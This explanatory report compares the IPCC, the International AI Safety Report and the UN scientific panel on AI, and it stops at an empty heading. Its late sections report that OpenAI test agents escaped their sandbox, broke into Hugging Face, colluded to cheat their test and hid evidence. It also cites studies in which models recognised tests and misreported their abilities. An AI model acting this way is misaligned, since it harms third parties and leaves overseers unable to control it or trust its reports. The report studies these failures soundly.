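Governments adopted many of these reforms in 2010 and 2011, together with a procedure for correcting errors. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records that one of the resulting bodies, the Conflict of Interest Committee, told delegates it had found no conflicts, and that India complained that another, the Executive Committee, had ignored its proposals for the timetable.

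The IPCC mainly lost trust. The basic finding that Himalayan glaciers are shrinking still held, and later reports projected large ice losses over the century.

### Refusing to welcome the 1.5°C report

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they invited the IPCC to write the special report on 1.5°C. All the governments present in October 2018 approved its summary, although the United States recorded that it did not endorse all the findings. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it.

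In diplomatic language, welcoming a report suggests agreement with it, while noting a report only confirms that it exists. According to the Aberystwyth article, the four governments feared that their earlier approval would look like an official endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. The talks work by consensus, so they could block the word "welcome". The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use the information in it. When negotiators discussed the report again in Bonn in June 2019, Saudi Arabia again resisted giving it more weight.

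None of this changed the report, and governments soon accepted its main numbers. The report had found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 to 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of November 2021, governments recognised that the goal required a 45% cut by 2030 and net zero around mid-century. The four countries that had objected in Katowice accepted this text. Joe Biden had by then succeeded Donald Trump, which partly explains the change. But Saudi Arabia and Russia had not changed leaders, and they accepted much more in Glasgow than they had refused in Katowice.

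### The dispute over the timetable

Since January 2024, governments have failed to agree on when the three main reports of the seventh assessment should appear. Many want all three finished by the end of the second global stocktake, due in late 2028 at COP33, that year's climate summit. Others want the reports on impacts and mitigation to follow in 2029. The timing matters because, in the first stocktake's decision, governments adopted many findings that some of them had resisted in IPCC sessions.

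At first they argued over two options. In October 2025 a compromise with longer timelines failed to bring the sides together, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025). At Addis Ababa in October 2026 a contact group received seven proposals and reduced them to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four as follows.

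| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only options 1 and 4 would deliver all the reports before COP33. Even then, the reports on impacts and mitigation could influence only the final political stage of the stocktake, because they would come out after its technical phase is due to end in June 2028. The mitigation report would come out ten months later under option 3 than under option 1, but if it missed this stocktake, governments would not hold another until 2033.

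The governments that want later dates have serious reasons. The IPCC selected the authors in August 2025, so the faster options would give them about three years to finish. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours a slower pace, calls this unprecedented. Government reviewers in countries with few experts would also have less time for each draft. If the reports came out in mid-2029, the cycle that began in July 2023 would have lasted about six years, which is not unusually long for the IPCC.

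Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus favoured 2029 for two of the reports. Several of these countries depend heavily on oil and gas exports. Accounts of China's position differ. The New Indian Express' *UN climate panel fails to agree date for global warming update* groups it with Saudi Arabia and India, while Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reports that at the November climate summit it supported Kenya's call for more time and resources for scientists from developing countries.

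Many poor countries reject the argument about fairness even though it is supposed to help them, and this is the strongest evidence against it. The chair of the Least Developed Countries group, which represents 44 of the poorest nations, signed a ministerial letter against delay and later called the delay a betrayal of vulnerable countries. Some governments may sincerely worry about rushed reviews, but the group's opposition makes it unlikely that concern for poor countries explains the whole deadlock.

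The deadlock favours governments that want later dates. The chair, Jim Skea, told the climate news site Carbon Brief in April 2026 that the IPCC could publish all the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. At Addis Ababa they failed to decide for the sixth time, and he suspended the session. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes him calling it a "profound disappointment". Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, warned that countries might have to plan their next steps without consensus on matters such as how far some warming could be reversed.

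When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027, after the deadline Skea had given. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Skea found the tone of the talks encouraging. But Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the science group, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

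Skea left the timetable off the agenda for March 2026 because he saw no flexibility among governments. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia, South Africa and others insisted on discussing it, so it would be too simple to say that one side refused to talk. Saudi Arabia warned that if the matter waited until October, the budget might fail as well, as it then did in Addis Ababa.

The dispute also affected routine business. Saudi Arabia and India demanded that the science group delete an annex about a workshop on tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. Skea pointed out that governments were not being asked to approve the annex. He then moved on without the panel taking note of the group's progress report.

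Governments could not agree on the minutes of the last three IPCC sessions. Germany and France objected that the drafts did not name the countries that had spoken. Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many speakers took each side and proposed identifying speakers only as developed or developing countries. India argued that the numbers did not matter because the panel decides by consensus. As long as the official minutes omit names, the public has to rely on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin to find out which governments blocked what.

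The authors can keep working without a timetable. Governments agreed on outlines for all three reports in February 2025, and the authors held their first joint meeting that December. So far the dispute has not removed any findings from the chapters, but it may keep the findings on impacts and mitigation out of the stocktake.

### The American withdrawal

No US delegation attended the IPCC session that opened in Hangzhou, China, on 24 February 2025. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes this as the first US absence in the IPCC's history. The United States also missed the next session, in Lima that October.

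On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies. The memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among the non-UN organisations, although two UN bodies founded it. It also covers the UN climate convention. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House accused many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies" and "global governance" in conflict with American sovereignty and economic strength. It did not dispute any particular IPCC finding.

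A country cannot formally resign from the IPCC, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the US withdrawal explains. Any member of the UN or WMO may take part, so a government leaves by ceasing to send delegates, nominate authors and contribute money. A later US president could reverse this by sending a delegation again. Leaving the UN climate convention, by contrast, is a legal step, and American lawyers disagree about whether the United States could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

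The IPCC has lost staff and money. NASA ended its contract for the unit that supported the IPCC's mitigation group. It also abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, who co-chairs that group. Calvin remained co-chair and presented the group's progress report in March 2026. The United States contributed nothing to the IPCC in 2025. Over the panel's history, the country has given about $67 million, or 30% of all voluntary contributions. That is more than four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor.

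When the first Trump administration cut its payments to the IPCC in 2017, other countries made up the difference. In March 2026 Sweden promised to raise its contribution by 150%, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that at current rates the trust fund would run out by 2028, about when the IPCC expects to finish the first of the main reports. The fund pays for scientists and officials from developing countries to attend meetings, so a shortage would reduce the participation that India, Kenya and others say they want to protect.

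American science is still well represented. The US government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, but other organisations did, and 55 of the authors work at American institutions. Governments normally pay for their authors' travel, but an alliance of American universities and research institutions is now raising money for it, with help from several philanthropic foundations.

Skea said after the withdrawal that the panel would continue to decide by consensus among its members. An absent government cannot object to a sentence or have its dissent recorded in a footnote. The withdrawal therefore removes a possible veto, but also a delegation that sometimes defended the authors' text, as it did in the 2023 argument over carbon dioxide and methane. If the United States stays away, its officials will not have questioned the seventh assessment's authors or agreed to the summaries, and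 a later administration will find it easier to treat the reports as the work of other countries.

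## How the International AI Safety Report works without government approval

The International AI Safety Report does not need government approval. Its chair and writers decide what goes into it, and governments can only advise them through the experts they nominate. A delegation therefore cannot delete a finding or delay an edition, whereas delegations have done this at the IPCC. But because no government has agreed to the text, a minister can later dispute the scientists' findings without contradicting their own government.

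### The Bletchley mandate

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including the United States and China committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The countries at the summit also agreed to support what the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) called an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the subject. Britain commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, to lead it.

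The AI report rests on a summit agreement, which is a weaker basis than the ozone panels have under the Montreal Protocol. No government has to do anything when an edition comes out.

### How the writers produce an edition

Britain provides the secretariat and has agreed with the participating countries to keep doing so until they find a suitable long-term international host for the report (UK government, 2025). Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and five at Mila in Montreal. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

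A foreign official could object to this as Adrian Tuck objected to NASA's sponsorship of the ozone assessment, but the AI report has no equivalent of WMO to issue it. It relies instead on a promise from the British government. In his foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it was important to him that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

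The chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the rules. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out their first version, under which the process should be open and publicly known, subject to government secrecy. For the 2026 edition, the work went as follows:

1. The writers drafted their sections, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts.
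2. The secretariat sent a combined draft to the panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to companies and civil society organisations.
3. The writers and the chair considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

Governments nominate the panel's members but not the writers. None of the 33 writers listed in 2026 named a developer of leading AI models as an employer, and most worked at universities, think tanks or small research organisations. Ten worked at American universities or the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, and one worked at Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. A government that distrusts Western experts can nominate someone to the panel but would find few of its own people among the writers.

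The panel's members have different jobs. In 2025 the American member was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, the Chinese member was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. A serving official's comment may well be his government's position, while a professor's may be only his own opinion. For the interim report, the panel helped shape the scope and later commented on the full draft. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, members will also share and promote the findings in their countries. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution to the 2026 edition as "technical feedback only".

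Panel members could record any remaining disagreement at the back of the interim report. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He thought the tone was too negative and might make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the report's effect on them. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The Chinese, American and Saudi nominees recorded no dissent, but this is weak evidence that they agreed. They may have obtained changes earlier or thought it pointless to object publicly to a non-binding text.

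The later editions have no separate page for dissent. They describe disagreements among scientists without identifying which panel members hold which view. According to the 2025 disclaimer, the report does not represent even the chair's views.

The report describes ways to manage risks without recommending any particular policy. This makes it easier for governments with very different AI laws to take part, because nominating an expert does not commit them to regulation. Watson similarly took no position on CFC controls, either in his reports or in his own public statements. Bengio, however, does express views on policy outside the report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition, he said, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest".

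The chair had also warned for years that AI might threaten human survival, so a sceptical official can say that he had made up his mind before the work began. The best answer to this is the choice of contributors, who include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Four months before Bletchley, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Bengio co-wrote, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI based on the IPCC, a similar intergovernmental body on biodiversity, and the ozone panel. The commission would have covered much more than the report that governments commissioned in November. It would have studied dangerous capabilities, but also how AI could help countries develop, who would benefit, and how regulation might affect innovation.

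In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC as the report's inspiration, and the UK government has also described the report's guiding principles as inspired by the IPCC. But the AI report has no equivalent of the IPCC's approval plenary.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a 2024 paper by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who recommended that a UN panel cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks so that more countries would take part. They also wanted to involve policymakers, as the IPCC does. Bolin similarly argued that countries trust an assessment more if their own people have worked on it. Other researchers preferred to continue Bengio's report with its focus on the risks of advanced AI. A group at the Oxford Martin School suggested that national AI safety institutes write joint reports once or twice a year.

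The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN panel, in which an advisory council would approve each report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council could amend the wording by the same majority. The initiative argued that the panel would deal with questions beyond the scope of any traditional scientific body, and that the UN General Assembly already uses a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions. In a council of 30, it would take 11 members to block a report or an amendment, so no single member could do so. However, 20 members could rewrite a finding against the scientists' advice, unless the rules required the scientists to agree.

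One reason not to copy the IPCC is the time its process takes. The final government stage of its 2022 mitigation summary took 18 weeks. Bengio's team had about six months for the whole interim report, so a similar stage would have taken about two-thirds of that time.

The state of the science is another. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, lead a process guided by the IPCC's. The paper points out that experts disagree most about extreme risks. The IPCC's first authors could at least start from an agreed physical mechanism. In a plenary on loss of control of AI, a delegate could oppose almost any sentence by citing a respected scientist who rejects it.

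Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the way the IPCC brings together results from many independently developed models. But they expected an AI assessment to face commercial and geopolitical pressure to play down the risks of frontier systems, and saw no easy way to protect it while keeping participation broad. So far, the AI report has dealt with this problem by involving many governments but giving them little power over the text.

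### The editions and their findings

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report of May 2024. Bengio said it described a field still in "scientific discovery", not yet a settled science. The experts found that AI was already causing harm through scams, fake media and biased decisions, but they could not agree on how likely the more severe dangers were. Much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how fast AI would advance and how well society would limit the risks. No existing technique could give a quantitative guarantee that an advanced system was safe.

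The first full report, involving 96 experts, followed in January 2025. It added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and pointed out gaps in the evidence for policymakers. It also drew attention to AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision.

Work on the text of the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024, and shortly afterwards OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. The report's chair added a note under his own name (Bengio, 2025). He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently, and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the text was finished. A chair who needed government approval could not easily have added such a note at the last moment.

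*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) gave the pace of change as the reason for publishing shorter key updates between editions. The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 15 October 2025. It reported that developers had improved models by training them to work through problems in steps. On one set of software and reasoning tasks, the best systems succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier.

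The update contained two new findings on risk. Several developers had added safeguards to their latest models in case people used them to make biological or other weapons. In a few laboratory studies, models had recognised that researchers were testing them and had given misleading answers about their abilities or training objectives. The next update, released on 25 November, dealt with risk management and technical safeguards (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

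The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It adds forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The table compares some of its findings with those of the interim report.

| Risk | May 2024 | February 2026 |
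|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI-enabled hacking could emerge, but researchers disagree on the likelihood. | Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in attacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. |
| Biological weapons | AI-enabled attacks could emerge, but researchers disagree on the likelihood. | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons. |
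| Loss of control | It could happen, but experts do not agree on how likely it is or when. | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving. More models can tell tests from real use. |
| Jobs | AI could have large effects on the labour market. | Overall employment shows no effect, but demand for early-career workers shows signs of decline in some occupations, such as writing. |

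Observations had confirmed a disputed forecast about cyberattacks. The finding on biological weapons changed less than it may seem, because failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists.

### Evidence that belongs to companies

Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, which is how researchers traced the unexpected emissions to eastern China. But researchers who want to know what an AI system can do often depend on the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues write that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

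The report's references show how much it relies on AI companies. The report marks sources with an asterisk if they come from these companies or mainly from their employees. The 2026 edition lists 12 language systems as examples, and 11 of them have such a source. The exception is Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions. When Bengio wrote his note on o3, he had only OpenAI's early test results and no public information about how the model performed in real use. Part of the evidence for the finding on biological weapons is that companies' own tests led them to add safeguards.

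Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they may misread the results if they don't know what data the developer trained it on. If the training data contained the test questions, the model may have memorised the answers. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a popular programming test in which models reproduced up to 35% of the text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. In another study, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions.

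Governments can ask for access to models before release, but not all of them have the means or the relationships to get it. At Bletchley, the United States, Britain, the European Union and eight other countries joined leading companies in a separate statement on safety testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not join that statement, although it takes part in the joint assessment of the science. Even governments with good access may be unable to share what they learn, for commercial or security reasons. The British institute that houses the secretariat could therefore know something important about a model that the report's writers cannot publish.

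Bengio excluded companies from drafting and reviewing the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, though Kitano of Sony sat on the panel as Japan's nominee. Bengio then invited companies to submit evidence for the full report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the reviewers in 2025. OpenAI joined the list in 2026, but Zhipu was no longer on it and no other Chinese developer had replaced it. Reviewing a draft lets companies correct mistakes but does not oblige them to reveal unfavourable results.

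The workshop participants suggested that governments could help share information about incidents, and that the industry needed a neutral centre for exchanging information about risks. Either would give future writers more evidence from outside the companies, if those writers could access it.

### Criticisms of the report

Seoighe's complaint about tone was an early version of the objection that the report leans towards extreme risks. The objection is stronger for the 2026 edition, whose narrower scope leaves out several harms that already affect many people. Bengio and colleagues reply that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may choose ineffective measures, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues think this dilemma is hardest where scientists know least, and they expect other work, including that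 of the UN panel, to cover the wider social effects. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the space the report gives a risk is not a sign of how serious it is compared with risks outside the report.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full report from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in organisations and rules as well as machines. The paper credits the report with recognising that companies know more than governments and that competition can make safety a lower priority. But it objects that the proposed remedies are mostly technical, and argues that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. For example, a program that writes convincing fraudulent emails every time is reliable but harmful.

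The 2026 edition addresses part of this criticism. The 2025 chapter on remedies was called "Technical approaches to risk management". The 2026 chapter is called "Risk management" and includes sections on institutional problems and on helping society withstand AI-related harm.

Others may find the report too cautious. In 2024, it gave ministers a range of possible futures, from very good to very bad, without agreed probabilities. This was little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. The forecasts and scenarios in the 2026 edition partly address this problem.

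The 2026 edition also lacks the section on market concentration that appeared in the 2025 edition. The subject worries the report's chair, Bengio, who told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

### What governments took up

Governments have mostly used the report without officially adopting its findings. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page, for example, presents the findings and names Australia's panel member, but attributes the findings to the report. This helps officials and the public learn about AI safety without committing Australia to the findings.

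In their forewords, ministers have come closer to endorsing the report's findings. In 2025 Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain wrote that experts still disagreed about the direction of frontier AI and the scope of its impact. In 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, wrote that global frameworks for managing the risks "are still immature" and that the evidence had significant gaps. He was stating one of the report's main findings in his own name. But a foreword has less weight than a declaration or a negotiating position, and all three ministers came from countries that had hosted or were about to host a summit.

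The summit declarations contain less evidence of the report's influence. Bengio's team presented the interim report at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments warned of severe risks from systems that could help people make chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight. The interim report discusses both dangers, but it came out only days before the summit, when officials had probably drafted most of the statement. The Bletchley Declaration had raised similar concerns six months earlier. China attended the summit but did not join the statement, so the statement did not represent a shared official understanding between China and the United States.

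At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India were among about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement praised the earlier summits and mentioned risks to the reliability of information, but did not repeat the report's findings on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain, which had commissioned the report, complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security.

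Before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect the summit to produce treaties, but hoped it would help governments coordinate informally. Such coordination would be harder to trace to the report than a sentence in a declaration.

Chinese experts have contributed to all three reports. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, and China has nominated a panel member for each report. These experts can explain the findings to Chinese officials in private, which may matter more than public statements. But their participation does not show that the government accepts the findings. Like the report, China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee in September 2024, warns that AI might escape human control. Chinese researchers could have reached this view without the report, so the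 similarity alone is not evidence that the report influenced the framework.

### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States was on the panel for the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, while the other 29 countries all remained. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 nations, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries). In October 2025, the first key update still gave the number of countries as 30.

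Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He said "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. American officials may have objected to something in the text. They may also have been following a wider policy, since President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international bodies less than a month earlier. Without an official explanation, there is no good reason to treat the refusal as a rejection of any particular finding.

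The United States government nominated an expert for the 2025 edition, whose name appeared in the report, but it did not endorse the findings. People often say that it "backed" the edition, though the disclaimer stated that the report did not represent the views of any government. The writers finished under President Biden, and the edition came out nine days after Trump took office. The Biden administration had therefore been willing to take part, while in 2026 the Trump administration refused to have its name on the report, but neither adopted the findings as its own view.

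Under IPCC rules, an American delegation that objected to the text could have prolonged the negotiations or had its dissent recorded in a footnote. Bengio's team could publish on time without the United States, and American researchers continued to write for the report. But other governments learned less about the American position. A Chinese official could see in 2025 that a US Department of Commerce employee had been willing to put his name to the process, but could not tell in 2026 whether the Americans disputed the science or did not want to take part.

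## How the UN panel on AI reports soon after an event

The United States kept its name off the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026 without giving a reason. Nine days after the report came out, the UN General Assembly voted on the 40 members of its own scientific panel on AI, and the American delegation explained its opposition.

The UN panel publishes a report every year, but it may also issue a short brief whenever it thinks a subject needs one. It issued the first brief in September 2026, ten weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

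### What the resolution set up

The Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, leaving out military uses. Its annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", so no government has to request one. The resolution sets out how the UN chooses the members:

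1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications from anyone.
2. Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, balancing expertise, region and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
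4. The Assembly appoints them for three years.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The nominees included a research head at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report.

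Governments therefore have a say in who sits on the panel but not in what it writes. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during a review in its 2027–28 session. Governments could use that review to punish the panel for an unwelcome report, but this would be much slower than deleting a sentence from the report.

The resolution does not set rules for how the panel should review its drafts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes this to governments' failure to agree on detailed principles. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules. The omission gives the UN panel more freedom, but it leaves outsiders with no agreed standard for judging whether a brief has been reviewed enough.

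### How the United States, China and Russia voted

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States, China and Russia all let it pass. The United States could have objected. According to a UN account of the proceedings, it cast the only vote against another text, which passed by 114 to 1.

In February 2026 they did oppose the panel, when the Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The United Nations reported that Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

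The American representative said that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members. The first objection fits a regulator better than a scientific panel, since the panel has no authority over AI. The second concerns the panel's legitimacy. The United States cannot have invented this complaint to escape an unwelcome finding, because the panel had not yet written anything.

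Trump was president on both occasions, so a change of government does not explain the different responses. His order to leave 66 international bodies, which came between the two occasions, probably explains more. A government can support the appointments without accepting anything the members later write, so China's vote does not prove that it trusts the panel's science.

### The July report and the Geneva dialogue

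The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began their terms on 12 February 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, less than 20 weeks later. The *Preliminary Report* describes their mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. It covers seven areas, including health and education, the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

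Its central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with what AI systems can do. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they had not. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists other findings:

- Criminals have used AI in cyberattacks.
- Researchers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.
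- Chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs regardless of accuracy have been linked to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.

The report also described benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer.

Some of the findings mattered most to countries without large AI companies. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Many governments could not evaluate the most advanced systems themselves. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the UN sent the findings to all 193 member states, and that Ressa said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

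Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One plenary, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, dealt with science and shared understanding. The panel wanted its report to give delegates a common starting point, but governments were not asked to adopt the findings. Under the resolution, the dialogue's two co-chairs were to write a summary in their own names.

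The panel will present its next annual report at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Only that dialogue's co-chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings". Those consultations could produce a shared official understanding, which the Geneva meeting was not set up to do.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the July findings without criticism. Its article *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. Chinese officials could read the warning in their own state media, but the article did not present it as their government's view.

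### From the breach to the brief

Four days after the Geneva meeting ended, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their restricted environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the dates below.

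| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 7 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports | 44 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 70 |

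Publicly establishing what had happened in the hack took just over six weeks, and the panel published less than four weeks later. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report, dates the hack "between May and July", perhaps because it includes the agents' earlier activity.

The panel released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. An assessment released in October might have been more thorough, but it would have come too late for that gathering.

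### What the panel concluded

The brief distinguishes two kinds of AI failure. In the first, a system makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and developers can often fix this by making it more competent. In the second, which researchers call misalignment, the system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, and better planning can make the problem worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's view that the July incident was a documented example of misalignment, because the agents had worked together to cheat on their test and hide the evidence.

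The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He added that all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

The immediate, familiar lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better isolation would have stopped this attack, but if the panel's worry is right, it might not stop a more capable agent that understood the safeguards and planned around them. The panel also thought that a failure at one company could spread across borders, and suggested that AI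 safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. A minister could learn from it that a particular kind of failure is possible, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

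### What the evidence could support

The panel did not investigate the breach itself. According to dpa-AFX, the brief gives figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, which METR had already given in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had run the test, so the panel relied on the company's records and on investigators who had studied the agents' behaviour. It could compare their accounts with wider research on misalignment, but it had no independent measurement like the air samples that revealed the illegal CFC-11.

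It was hardest to establish why the agents acted as they did. The brief described their goal as cheating. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had assigned neither goal, so the difference does not undermine the finding of misalignment. But it does show that investigators had to interpret the agents' messages and actions, and the panel had less than four weeks to compare interpretations.

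Researchers also cannot tell from one incident how common such behaviour is. To estimate that, they would need to know how many similar tests, at OpenAI and elsewhere, ended without an escape. Bengio said that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, which supports the claim that the problem is real but does not establish how often it occurs.

### How governments responded

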